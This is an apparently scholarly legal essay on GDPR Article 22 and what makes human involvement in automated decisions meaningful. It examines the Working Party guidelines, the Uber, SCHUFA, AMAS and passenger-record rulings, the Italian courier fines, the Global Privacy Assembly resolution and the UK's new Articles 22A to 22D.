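In 2017 the privacy lawyer Eduardo Ustaran told the journalist David Meyer that Article 22 is not a ban (*Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*). Ustaran argued that the article belongs to a chapter on the rights of data subjects, which is meant to give people control, not to prohibit what companies do. Lawmakers also stated a ban explicitly when they wanted one. Article 9 says that the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", and Article 22 contains no such words.

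The Working Party used the annex to its final text to answer the first point. It noted that the same chapter contains Articles 13 and 14, which oblige controllers to inform people who have not asked for anything, so a provision in that chapter need not depend on a request. It also argued that the other reading would make the contract and consent exceptions useless. Under that reading, an applicant who objected would get a human, which an applicant whose decision falls under either exception can already get by asking. This is a better argument than either side's appeal to headings because it depends on how the paragraphs work together, but it does not explain why lawmakers avoided the plain wording of Article 9.

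Mike considers the dispute settled, because the Court of Justice confirmed in its SCHUFA judgment that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle. Mike also prefers this result for a practical reason. If people had to learn about an automated decision and then object to it, the burden would fall mainly on those least able to cope with it. For example, the 1,700 applicants below the bank's cut may not know that there was one.

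The "meaningful" standard applies from the start if the provision is a ban. Under a right to object, it would matter mostly for the review that follows an objection, and the distinction between the two human roles would largely disappear.

A ban also has drawbacks. Jisc, the British body that provides digital services to universities, warned in its response to the draft, *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017), that cautious organisations would put people into processes that worked better without them. Universities use software to notice when students fall behind and to send them reminders. Jisc thought it would breach students' privacy if tutors had to review every message, and students had said they feared that such reports might affect their marks. But a reminder hardly has a legal or similarly significant effect, so Article 22 would not normally cover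 it, and the example supports a clear threshold more than it supports abandoning the ban.

### Does the rule reward firms for adding a human?

Critics have objected that a ban with an exit for human involvement can leave people worse off. The argument has four premises:

1. The ban in Article 22, and the right to have a person reconsider a refusal, apply only to solely automated decisions.
2. A bank can take its decisions outside Article 22 by giving a person a meaningful part in them.
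3. The bank chooses whether to do this, and it gains from doing so, because it then needs no exception and owes applicants no reconsideration.
4. An applicant whose refusal involved a person may need a reconsideration as much as one whose refusal came from a program alone.

It follows that the bank can profit from adding a person while the applicant loses protection.

The first premise follows from the text. The second is also hard to deny, because the Working Party itself told controllers not covered by an exception that they could still base decisions on profiles by "significantly increasing the level of human intervention". Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) observed in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition.

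The third premise depends on what human review costs. A reviewer who reads files properly is expensive, so a bank might find it cheaper to rely on contract or consent and reconsider the few refusals that applicants contest. A token reviewer costs little but doesn't pass the test. In 2017, Sandra Wachter and colleagues feared that token involvement would be enough, based on a 2014 German judgment about the older Directive. Lazcoz and de Hert reply that such a low standard contradicts the guidelines. They are right about the standard, but a bank may care more about the chance of being caught. If outsiders can rarely prove what a reviewer did, the bank has reason to look for the cheapest arrangement that an authority is unlikely to challenge.

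The fourth premise is true of some applicants, because a competent person who studies the file may correct the mistake that the applicant would have complained about. But people also make mistakes. The guidelines require a "thorough assessment" only after a decision, so the human check that takes a refusal outside Article 22 may be the only one it gets.

The usual reply is that the rest of the GDPR still applies. CIPL argued in 2017 that nobody should treat Article 22 as the only protection against automated decisions. The ICO, the British regulator, likewise reminds organisations in *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?* that they must follow the data-protection principles and have a lawful basis even when a human is involved.

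According to the Working Party, the bank must tell applicants that it profiles them and bases a decision on the profile, whether or not Article 22 applies. The applicants' general right to have errors corrected covers the score itself. If they object to processing based on legitimate interests, the bank must show compelling grounds to continue. The impact assessment may also lead the bank to offer voluntarily what Article 22 would have required, such as a way to oppose the decision.

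The reply disproves the claim that an applicant outside Article 22 has no protection, but it does not answer the narrower complaint about reconsideration. Suppose the bank's data are accurate, it has informed the applicant properly, and the analyst has given too much weight to the arrears from the hospital stay. The applicant then has no error to correct. A successful objection would stop the bank from processing the application, which would not help the applicant get a loan. The impact assessment covers the bank's system as a whole and gives this applicant no way to reopen the case. Fairness is the most promising of the remaining duties, but it is a general principle, and the applicant would have to persuade an authority or a court that the bank had broken it.

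It is also uncertain what explanation the applicant could demand. The GDPR ties the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to Article 22 decisions, and the Working Party described providing it in other cases only as good practice. Mike cites research showing that national courts disagree about whether the right of access to this information extends beyond Article 22 decisions.

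The objection is therefore strong only where a bank can pass off hurried reviews as meaningful ones, and that is mainly a problem of enforcement. A bank that employs real reviewers already gives applicants some protection, at its own expense. In both cases, though, some applicants lose the right to have a person reconsider a refusal. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving that right to every applicant who receives a serious refusal, whether a program or a person made the first decision. Lazcoz and de Hert's proposal to write "meaningful" into paragraphs 1 and 3 would not have the same effect, because the right would still depend on a solely automated decision.

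## How courts have read the requirement

Some of the most detailed rulings on human reviewers come from Amsterdam, where London drivers backed by the App Drivers and Couriers Union sued Uber and its rival Ola over the software behind their taxi apps. The district court accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers in 2021, but the court of appeal mostly rejected a nearly identical account in 2023.

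### The Amsterdam rulings of March 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases that month, two against Uber and one against Ola. In all three it treated a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human intervention in the decision-making process", a definition that Lazcoz and de Hert trace to the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines. The judges used "intervention" to mean the human's part in the process before the decision.

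Two of the cases hardly touched on human reviewers. The drivers wanted to show how closely the software managed them, which would have helped prove that they were employees, so they asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR entitles people to receive about Article 22 decisions. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that most of these requests failed because the drivers had not shown that the software affected them significantly. The court reached this conclusion about Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, and about Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and allocation of trips.

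By contrast, Ola's system automatically deducted money from a driver's earnings when it classified a ride as invalid. The court found that the deductions affected the driver's contractual rights and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no European court had previously recognised such a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

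The remaining case was about human involvement. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that the decisions were automated. Uber replied that its software only produced a fraud signal. A specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by the law firm De Clercq. The court held that this was meaningful human intervention.

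The court reached that conclusion without examining the team's work. The drivers had not contested Uber's description of it, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven. Gellert and colleagues called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had taken the decisions, but that holds only if the team worked as Uber said.

The same court reached the opposite result in a separate judgment that became public in April 2021. It found that Uber's dismissal of another group of drivers was solely automated and gave Uber a week to restore their accounts, the UK Human Rights Blog reported in *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling has little value as a precedent because Uber did not appear in court and nobody argued its side. An Uber spokesperson told ITV News, in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for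 app fraud* (2021), that the default judgment was "automatic and not considered". The drivers' lawyer said that bailiffs had served the papers at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters.

### What changed the result on appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the closed accounts again and found for three of the four drivers. Uber described its process much as it had before. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and that two members of the risk team took the final decision. The protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output.

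On paper, this team met every part of the Working Party's test. Its members could decline to close an account, specialised in fraud, and had to look at more than the machine's signal, and the result depended on their agreement. The appeal court looked instead at what they had done in these drivers' cases. Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted drivers 1, 2 and 4 or let them give their side. The messages telling these three that their accounts were closed mentioned fraud but gave no details.

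The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team ever spoke to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block and based its decision on the conversation. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, reports that the team was based in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It also repeats the Working Party's requirement that oversight be meaningful and not a token act.

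Driver 3 lost, although the software, team and protocols were the same. It was undisputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found this enough to make actual human intervention plausible. Driver 3's message had also described the conduct in question, but BDK Advokati's account suggests that the interview was decisive.

The Working Party's test does not require anyone to hear the data subject before a decision. The appeal court seems to have used contact with the drivers as evidence that somebody had really considered their cases. That makes sense, because a driver can confirm or deny that a conversation took place, while only the company knows what an employee looked at on a screen. But contact is imperfect evidence, since an employee could carefully check a driver's trips against location records without phoning anyone, and an interview could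 be a formality after the team had decided.

The two courts differed mainly over proof. In 2021 the first court accepted Uber's account because the drivers had not contested it, and in 2023 the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not substantiated it. The GDPR supports the appeal court, since it makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows the data-protection principles. This also makes it less of a problem that outsiders can rarely prove what a reviewer did, because a bank or a taxi company with no records of real review has a weak case. The ruling establishes only that Uber failed to show that the Kraków team did more than click through its files.

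The result also determined who received an explanation. Uber had refused to explain its fraud detection because it regarded the details as trade secrets. The appeal court held that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary, so drivers 1, 2 and 4 were entitled to information about the decisions. The court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so driver 3, who had been interviewed, had no right to learn how the software had contributed, even though the interview may have changed nothing.

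Metikoš (2023) criticised that limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The GDPR requires the information "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, and Metikoš argued that this phrase allows the right to cover other cases too. The appeal court had relied partly on the Working Party's guidelines, which give people a right to information about solely automated decisions but do not expressly rule out a wider right. In 2020, Austria's data-protection authority had granted a request for such information even though the decision was not solely automated, so driver 3's request might have succeeded there.

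In two parallel rulings on the same day, the appeal court also granted most of the drivers' requests about how rides were allocated, fares calculated and fraud risk scored. Uber was slow to comply with the rulings against it. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

### SCHUFA: from the clerk's conduct to the weight of the score

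The Amsterdam judges assumed that the decision was Uber's, because Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts. In lending, one company often calculates a score and another grants or refuses the loan, so each can say that the other makes the real decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret, and said that its business customers took the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score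 itself could be an Article 22 decision.

The Court said yes on 7 December 2023. The reasoning in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) has four steps:

1. Article 22 applies to a "decision", and the GDPR does not define the term. Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure", so the term is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Calculating the score is profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described it as automated, so this condition is met.
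3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Lenders draw strongly on the score, and a low one leads to a refusal "in almost all cases", so the score affects the applicant significantly.
4. A score that plays a determining role in the granting of credit is therefore itself a decision, and the agency that calculates it is the one taking it.

The Court supported this result by pointing to the rule's purpose. If the score only prepared the lender's decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, because it would not have decided anything. The lender could not give one either, because it generally does not know how the score works. SCHUFA also would not have to meet the conditions in the rest of Article 22.

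The second step is the weakest, because profiling is not always solely automated. Under the guidelines, as Lazcoz and de Hert quote them, an activity can still count as profiling when a human is involved. This made no difference in the case, since nobody claimed that SCHUFA's staff worked out scores by hand, but it means that the judgment contains almost no guidance on what a person must do for a decision not to be "solely" automated.

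The Working Party's test concerns the bank clerk who receives the score. After SCHUFA, the agency has already taken a decision by the time the file reaches that clerk, so nothing the clerk does can count as human involvement in that decision. The clerk's conduct still matters as evidence of how much weight the lender gives the score. If clerks often lend to people with low scores, the lender probably does not draw strongly on the scores.

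The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose two lenders each refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score. Clerks at the first confirm the refusals without reading the files, while experienced officers at the second study each file and find good reasons to refuse. Only the first lender fails the Working Party's test. "Draws strongly" could mean that the score causes the refusals, in which case the second lender might fall outside the judgment. It could also mean only that refusals nearly always follow low scores, which is true of both lenders. The Court did not have to choose between these readings, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with someone.

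Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. An agency could therefore be making an Article 22 decision when it sells a score to one lender but not when it sells the same score to another. It may not know which sales involve such a decision, because it does not see how its customers use the score.

The judgment also weakens an earlier ruling on SCHUFA's scores, in the 2014 German case that had worried Sandra Wachter and colleagues. A credit agency can no longer keep its score outside the rule by pointing to a person at the lender who is only nominally involved in the decision.

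But the Court did not reject the Working Party's test. In its reasoning on Article 22(1), it did not cite the guidelines or describe any human involvement as "meaningful". The word appears only in the phrase "meaningful information". The Court also stressed that three parties were involved, which created the gap in protection. The test is still clearly useful where one organisation runs the software and takes the decision, as Uber did. A court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to a score that a bank calculates itself, but the gap there is smaller because the bank can explain its own score.

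The judgment may even have strengthened the right to human intervention after a decision. Article 22(3) requires such intervention only when a controller relies on contract or consent. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also provide at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to challenge the decision. So if a law authorises an agency's scoring, the applicant should be able to ask for someone at the agency to intervene.

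The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. It had serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. It had not yet ruled in February 2024, according to a presentation by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024).

### Reviewing matches of air passengers

The CJEU had already considered human reviewers in June 2022, under a different law. A 2016 EU directive makes airlines send passenger name records, the data that travellers supply when they book, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with criteria fixed in advance to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged the national law that implemented the directive.

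The directive requires staff to review every match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it on. It also forbids the authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal or similarly serious effects solely because of the automated processing. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly, limiting the powers it grants to what is "strictly necessary", in the words of the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). The human review was one reason it could uphold the directive. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 staff had found the software to be wrong about at least five of every six people it identified.

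In *Ligue des droits humains ASBL v Conseil des ministres* (2022), the CJEU held that member states must give the staff who review matches clear and precise rules with objective criteria. Staff use these to check whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes covered, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. The unit must document the processing, including the human review, so that others can verify its lawfulness. When the police or another authority decides what to do next, it must give preference to the result of the human review over that of the software.

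This is more specific than the Working Party's test. The guidelines do not specify what a reviewer should check for. The Court did not need the word "meaningful" because it could work from the phrase in the directive.

The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention. With some of these systems, staff might be unable to find out why the program had produced a match, which would make the individual review pointless. The Court thus came close to holding that people cannot properly review the output of a model that nobody can interpret, the problem Privacy International had raised in 2017. But the ruling concerned only air passengers, and it rested partly on the directive's requirement that the criteria be fixed in advance, which Article 22 does not contain.

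In February 2020, a Dutch court showed that judges can protect people from risk scores without deciding what counts as human involvement. The case concerned SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud with benefits, allowances and taxes. Lazcoz and de Hert report that The Hague District Court expressly left open whether SyRI's risk reports were automated decisions under the GDPR. The court tested the SyRI legislation against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and treated the significant effect of a risk report as an important factor. Under that approach, a government cannot end the inquiry by showing that an official reads the reports.

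### The Austrian employment service

The longest of these disputes concerned AMAS, a system that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work but never used nationwide. AMAS sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the AMS intended to spend the most on the middle group. Advisers would still make the final decision, for example on whether someone received an expensive training course.

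In August 2020, a few months before the planned launch, Austria's data-protection authority banned the system. It saw no sufficient legal basis for the processing and also considered it prohibited automated decision-making. According to the procedural history in Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a later judgment from Austria's highest administrative court, the authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to the advisers. But it objected that these guidelines did not bind the AMS and that nobody could check whether staff followed them.

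The objection was serious because an employer can withdraw an internal instruction at any time, and a busy adviser may ignore it. The Federal Administrative Court nevertheless ruled for the AMS in December 2020. The data protection authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which overturned that ruling on 21 December 2023 and ordered a new examination.

The Austrian judges applied SCHUFA, which had been decided two weeks earlier. On their reading, profiling is itself a decision if its result decisively guides what somebody does later. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, also trace this reasoning from SCHUFA to the Austrian case. The two cases differ more than they may appear to. In SCHUFA the score came from an outside company, whereas at the AMS a single public body would have calculated the jobseeker's chances and decided on the support.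 Applicants would therefore not have faced two organisations that each disclaimed responsibility. The Austrian court thus considered how much weight a score carried in a case where the Working Party's test could have been enough on its own.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. It found that advisers kept full authority over decisions and could use additional information to override the program, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). It therefore held that AMAS was not prohibited automated decision-making. The court allowed no further ordinary appeal, although the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

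The victory had little practical value because the AMS had been required in 2020 to delete the data and everything it had developed for the system. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said the deletion had destroyed almost all of an investment of about €2.5 million. Kopf does not plan to revive the system and said that one would probably use AI today instead of the older statistical method, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

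Because the ban kept AMAS from running nationwide, the judges had no record of how often advisers across the country overrode it. They could establish that advisers were allowed to depart from its result, but not how many would have done so after a year of routine use. The 2025 ruling is therefore better evidence about a system's design than about its use.

### Disputes since SCHUFA

The Austrian court restated the test of decisive influence after the AMS case, in a June 2026 decision that annulled a lower court's ruling of November 2025. The dispute concerned a request for personal data first made in 2021 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

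SCHUFA also gives complainants a reason to pursue the agency and its customer together, since they may not know which of the two an authority will regard as having taken the decision. In August 2024 someone represented by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, brought an Article 22 complaint against both the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, according to the decision of Austria's data-protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

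In the Netherlands, a foundation has brought a collective claim against Uber. According to *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, published by Rechtspraak, the foundation argues that Uber's system sets drivers' pay for each ride and allocates the rides without any human intervention, and that no exception in Article 22 applies. These are allegations, not court findings. If the system does work this way, whether an exception applies will matter more than the quality of human review, since a company could hardly employ people to examine every fare.

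### Agreement, conflict and the sources of the standard

None of these courts held that a person's mere presence is enough. Even the Amsterdam District Court, which accepted Uber's description without testing it, required the human's part to be meaningful. The courts that looked closely at human involvement also considered whether the person could produce a different result from the machine's.

Courts disagree about what proves that human involvement is meaningful. The Austrian court in 2025 relied on the advisers' authority and their power to override the program. Uber's risk team had comparable powers, but the Amsterdam appeal court still wanted evidence that the team had used them. The facts may partly explain the difference, because Uber had closed real accounts and could have produced records, while the AMS program had been stopped before its launch. For a system already in use, the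 Amsterdam approach is more convincing, because an organisation can easily write an override power into its procedures without anyone using it.

Examining the reviewer can conflict with examining the weight given to the score. A diligent reviewer who nearly always agrees with a good program is meaningfully involved under the guidelines, but may still appear to draw strongly on its result. The courts have not yet settled how to treat an organisation in that position.

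The standards also came from different places:

| Ruling | What the court asked about the human or the score | Where the standard came from |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court, March 2021 | Was there "meaningful human intervention"? | The Working Party's guidelines |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Was the review more than "a purely symbolic act"? | The guidelines' contrast between meaningful oversight and a token act |
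| CJEU, Ligue des droits humains, June 2022 | Did staff review each match individually "by non-automated means"? | The directive on passenger name records |
| CJEU, SCHUFA, December 2023 | Does the lender draw "strongly" on the score? | The wording, context and purpose of Article 22 |
| Verwaltungsgerichtshof, December 2023 | Does the result decisively guide later action? | SCHUFA |

None of these standards comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The CJEU's reasoning on Article 22 in SCHUFA cites no source from that debate, and the commentators who discuss the Dutch rulings trace "meaningful" only as far back as the data-protection guidelines. If the Working Party took the word from the weapons campaigners, the Amsterdam judges could have adopted it without knowing its origin.

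## How regulators and legislators have spelled it out

Regulators and legislators have tried to describe in advance how much human involvement is enough, whereas courts decide afterwards whether a particular organisation did enough. The Working Party's description in 2017 was only a few sentences long. Newer documents also cover reviewers' workload, training, on-screen interface and fear of their manager. The United Kingdom has put the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into a statute, and California has written its own definition.

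### The Global Privacy Assembly's six considerations

The Global Privacy Assembly, a yearly meeting of privacy and data-protection authorities from around the world, met in Seoul from 15 to 19 September 2025, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's notice *Global Privacy Assembly 2025* (2025). The meeting produced the *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Canada's privacy commissioner submitted the resolution, and 13 other authorities co-sponsored it, including those of France, Ireland, Belgium and South Korea. The US Federal Trade Commission abstained. The resolution is not binding, but many of its supporters also enforce the GDPR.

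The Global Privacy Assembly's *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the project under its original name, as work on "human review of AI systems under the GDPR/data protection legislation". The final text mostly uses "oversight", which the assembly distinguished from review. Oversight takes place throughout the decision-making process. Review is one activity within oversight, and takes place after a decision, when the affected person can put their side of the case. The clerk who checks a refusal before it goes out is carrying out oversight, and the employee who reconsiders it at the applicant's request is carrying out review. The Working Party had made much the same distinction in 2018 between "involvement" and "intervention".

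The assembly then described a decision as fully automated if there is no "sufficient and meaningful human oversight" that provides for the data subject's right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Read literally, this means that a bank whose analysts study every file would still be making fully automated decisions if it gave applicants no way to challenge them. Applicants would then no longer lose the right to a reconsideration because a person was involved earlier. But Article 22 doesn't define automated decisions this way, and the drafters probably just conflated human involvement in making a decision with the right to challenge it afterwards.

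The resolution centers on a list of six considerations that may affect whether oversight is meaningful. The first is agency. Overseers need "effective control and autonomy" and must feel able to use them without fear of repercussions. This adds to the Working Party's requirement of authority, because an analyst can have authority on paper but be discouraged from using it by a manager who complains about every approval.

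The Working Party's test does not include clarity of role. The organisation should make clear whether the overseer is assessing a decision the system has already made, accepting or changing a recommendation, or treating the output as one input among many. An analyst at the bank who thinks the job is to catch typing errors will let through a refusal with correct data and a bad reason, and nobody will judge the merits if the bank assumes the analyst is doing so.

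Knowledge and expertise, as the assembly described them, cover the subject matter, the system's workings and limits, and automation bias. Resources include sufficient time, a reasonable workload, readable data, information about the system's training data and logic, and colleagues to ask. Neither the Working Party nor the assembly set a minimum time, but it is now much harder to defend an analyst's 40 seconds per file by pointing to the analyst's formal powers. The assembly also said that, where appropriate, the overseer may need to question the affected person in order to carry out the review. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had treated contact with Uber's drivers as evidence that a real review had taken place.

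Timing affects whether the overseer can still do anything. The assembly thought oversight unlikely to be meaningful if recourse comes only after a person has experienced the effects of a decision. This view is hard to reconcile with Article 22(3), which lets a bank automate a refusal and reconsider it later. A week's delay may matter little to someone who can still get the loan, but a courier whose account the software blocked will have lost a week's pay by the time someone reviews the decision.

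The last consideration, evaluation and accountability, is that the organisation should judge its overseers on whether they did the task diligently, not on how the decision turned out. If the bank counts every defaulted loan against the analyst who approved it, the analyst soon learns to agree with the program, because nobody is blamed for refusing a loan.

The assembly wrote that "some or all" of these considerations may matter, so an organisation cannot count how many it meets and know that its human involvement is meaningful. It also refined one of the Working Party's requirements by saying that overseers should have all the information relevant to the decision but no other personal data. The underwriter in the earlier example should see the letter about the hospital stay but not the rest of the applicant's medical records.

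### Planted errors and decisions nobody can check

A bank cannot tell from the override rate whether its analysts are paying attention. If they change two results in a hundred, the program may be very good or the analysts may not be checking carefully. The Global Privacy Assembly suggested "secret shopping", which means deliberately sending overseers incorrect decisions to see whether they notice.

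Suppose the bank mixes 50 refusals it knows to be wrong into a month's files and makes sure that none of them reaches a real applicant. An analyst who catches 45 is evidently reading the files, while one who catches only two is not, even if the job description requires it. Such test results would also help an organisation in court, as Uber's defeat in Amsterdam suggests.

The method works only for mistakes the bank can identify with confidence. It reveals little about borderline cases on which experienced lenders disagree, and those may be the cases where a human adds the most. Analysts who know about the planted files may also read more carefully than usual, though that would probably be good for applicants.

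The assembly's advice that overseers document their decisions, "particularly" when they reject the system's result, could backfire. The purpose is sensible, because a pattern of rejections can reveal a fault in the system, and careless reviewers can introduce bias of their own. But if only disagreement requires paperwork, a busy analyst has a reason to agree, because it's quicker. A bank could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases.

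The authorities also admitted that meaningful oversight is sometimes impossible, because a system may make too many decisions, or make them too fast, for anyone to monitor each one. Setting ride prices and allocating trips to drivers are plausible examples. For such systems, the assembly recommended alternatives such as analysing samples of decisions to check that the process works as expected.

Sampling may improve a system, but it does not take the unsampled decisions outside Article 22. If somebody examines one refusal in a hundred, nobody has influenced the other 99, and the company still needs one of the exceptions for them. The assembly did not suggest otherwise, and it added that human oversight cannot make up for a system that is badly designed or used for the wrong purpose. Its answer to Privacy International's old question about models that nobody can interpret was weaker. It asked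 organisations to make such systems more explainable but did not say what follows if they can't.

### Dutch and European guidance

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted the public in March 2025 on guidance about "meaningful human intervention" in algorithmic decisions. Like the Amsterdam judges, it uses "intervention" for the human's part before a decision. It says the person must contribute something to the decision, not just play a symbolic role. The authority groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance. It says that factors such as time pressure and an unclear interface can influence the outcome.

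The Dutch approach overlaps with much of the assembly's resolution but gives more weight to the people who buy and build the system. An analyst may be competent, independent and unhurried and still miss a mistake because the screen shows a large red "refuse" and hides the reasons behind three menus, a problem that training the analyst would do little to fix.

In September 2025, the month of the Seoul meeting, the European Data Protection Supervisor published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper argues that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems are too optimistic, and sets out practical measures for those who develop and use the systems. It is more sceptical than the resolution, which the Supervisor had co-sponsored, but the two are compatible. The assembly listed conditions that make oversight meaningful, and the Supervisor doubted that organisations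 can assume people will meet them.

None of this guidance has the force of law, and none of it specifies which shortcomings would get a bank fined. The best evidence of that is what authorities have punished.

### Fines for a missing human

The clearest cases come from Italian food delivery. In June 2021 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary, Foodinho, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software rated couriers and used the ratings to decide who could book shifts first, so a courier with a low rating could lose work. The Garante found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system or ensured that its results were accurate and fair. It also found that Foodinho had given couriers no procedure for obtaining human intervention, expressing their view or contesting a decision. A month later the Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million, largely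 because the company had not been open about how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts.

The Garante fined Foodinho again in November 2024, this time €5 million, in a case concerning more than 35,000 couriers. It had opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in 2022. According to press reports at the time, the company's system then sent the courier a standard message saying that it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms, a decision that apparently nobody had reviewed.

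Regulators have also fined banks over automated refusals, though not necessarily for a lack of human involvement. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had rejected a credit-card application. The customer had a good credit record and a regular high income, but on asking for the reason received only general information about the bank's scoring.

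These decisions show that authorities will enforce the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the duty to explain. They help less with the harder question of when a human reviewer does too little, because an authority that finds no procedure for human intervention does not have to assess a reviewer's competence, workload or independence. The Amsterdam judgment on Uber's risk team is therefore still a better guide to token review than the Italian fines. Most of the detailed criteria published in 2025 have not yet been decisive in a case.

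### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, the UK GDPR, with a nearly identical Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*, for the law firm Burges Salmon).

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This made the regulators' 2017 interpretation law in Britain. The article does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing the human's part to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, where the weight a lender gave to a score determined whether the score was a decision. Working mainly from a score could therefore count against finding a clerk's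 involvement meaningful, but the article doesn't specify how much reliance is too much.

Article 22B restricts fully automated decisions that are significant for a person and use special categories of data, such as health records. An organisation may make these decisions only with explicit consent, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The article also bars organisations from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime or responding to emergencies.

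All other significant decisions may now be fully automated on any of the usual grounds. The bank in the loan example no longer needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to refuse loans automatically, provided it does not use sensitive data. It may rely on its own ordinary legitimate interests, which the Working Party had excluded. The ICO says the changes turn "a prohibition with exceptions" into "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*).

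Article 22C sets out those safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decisions it has taken about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. These duties apply whichever legal ground it uses, whereas the safeguards in the EU's Article 22(3) expressly apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the London law firm Slaughter and May, adds that a general privacy notice does not satisfy the duty to tell people about decisions. A loan applicant is therefore more likely to learn that a program refused the loan.

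Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases in which there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. Such regulations could quickly settle some difficult cases, for example by declaring that a panel choosing from a shortlist is not meaningfully involved in rejecting the people whom software had already excluded. They could also declare that a light check is enough in a particular industry. The EU has no similar power, so its rule can change only through the courts or the full legislative process.

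The new law also changes the reasons for employing a reviewer. Under the old Article 22, meaningful human involvement exempted a bank from both the ban on solely automated decisions and the safeguards. In Britain it now usually exempts the bank only from the safeguards. A bank that would have paid clerks to click "confirm" can save their wages by automating openly and reconsidering the refusals that people contest. This removes some of the incentive to fake human involvement, except in decisions that use sensitive data. But more people will receive decisions that nobody has examined, and they will have to ask for a human, which those who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights may never do.

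### The ICO's draft of March 2026

The Act does not define "meaningful", so the details are again up to the ICO. It published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May, with a final version to follow (ICO, 2026). The text was still a draft in June. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the earlier guidance will stay available until the new text is final, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

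The draft's tests for a human's involvement, as Slaughter and May summarised them, are these:

- The person takes an active part, and the involvement is not tokenistic.
- The person has enough training and the right qualifications to understand how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong.
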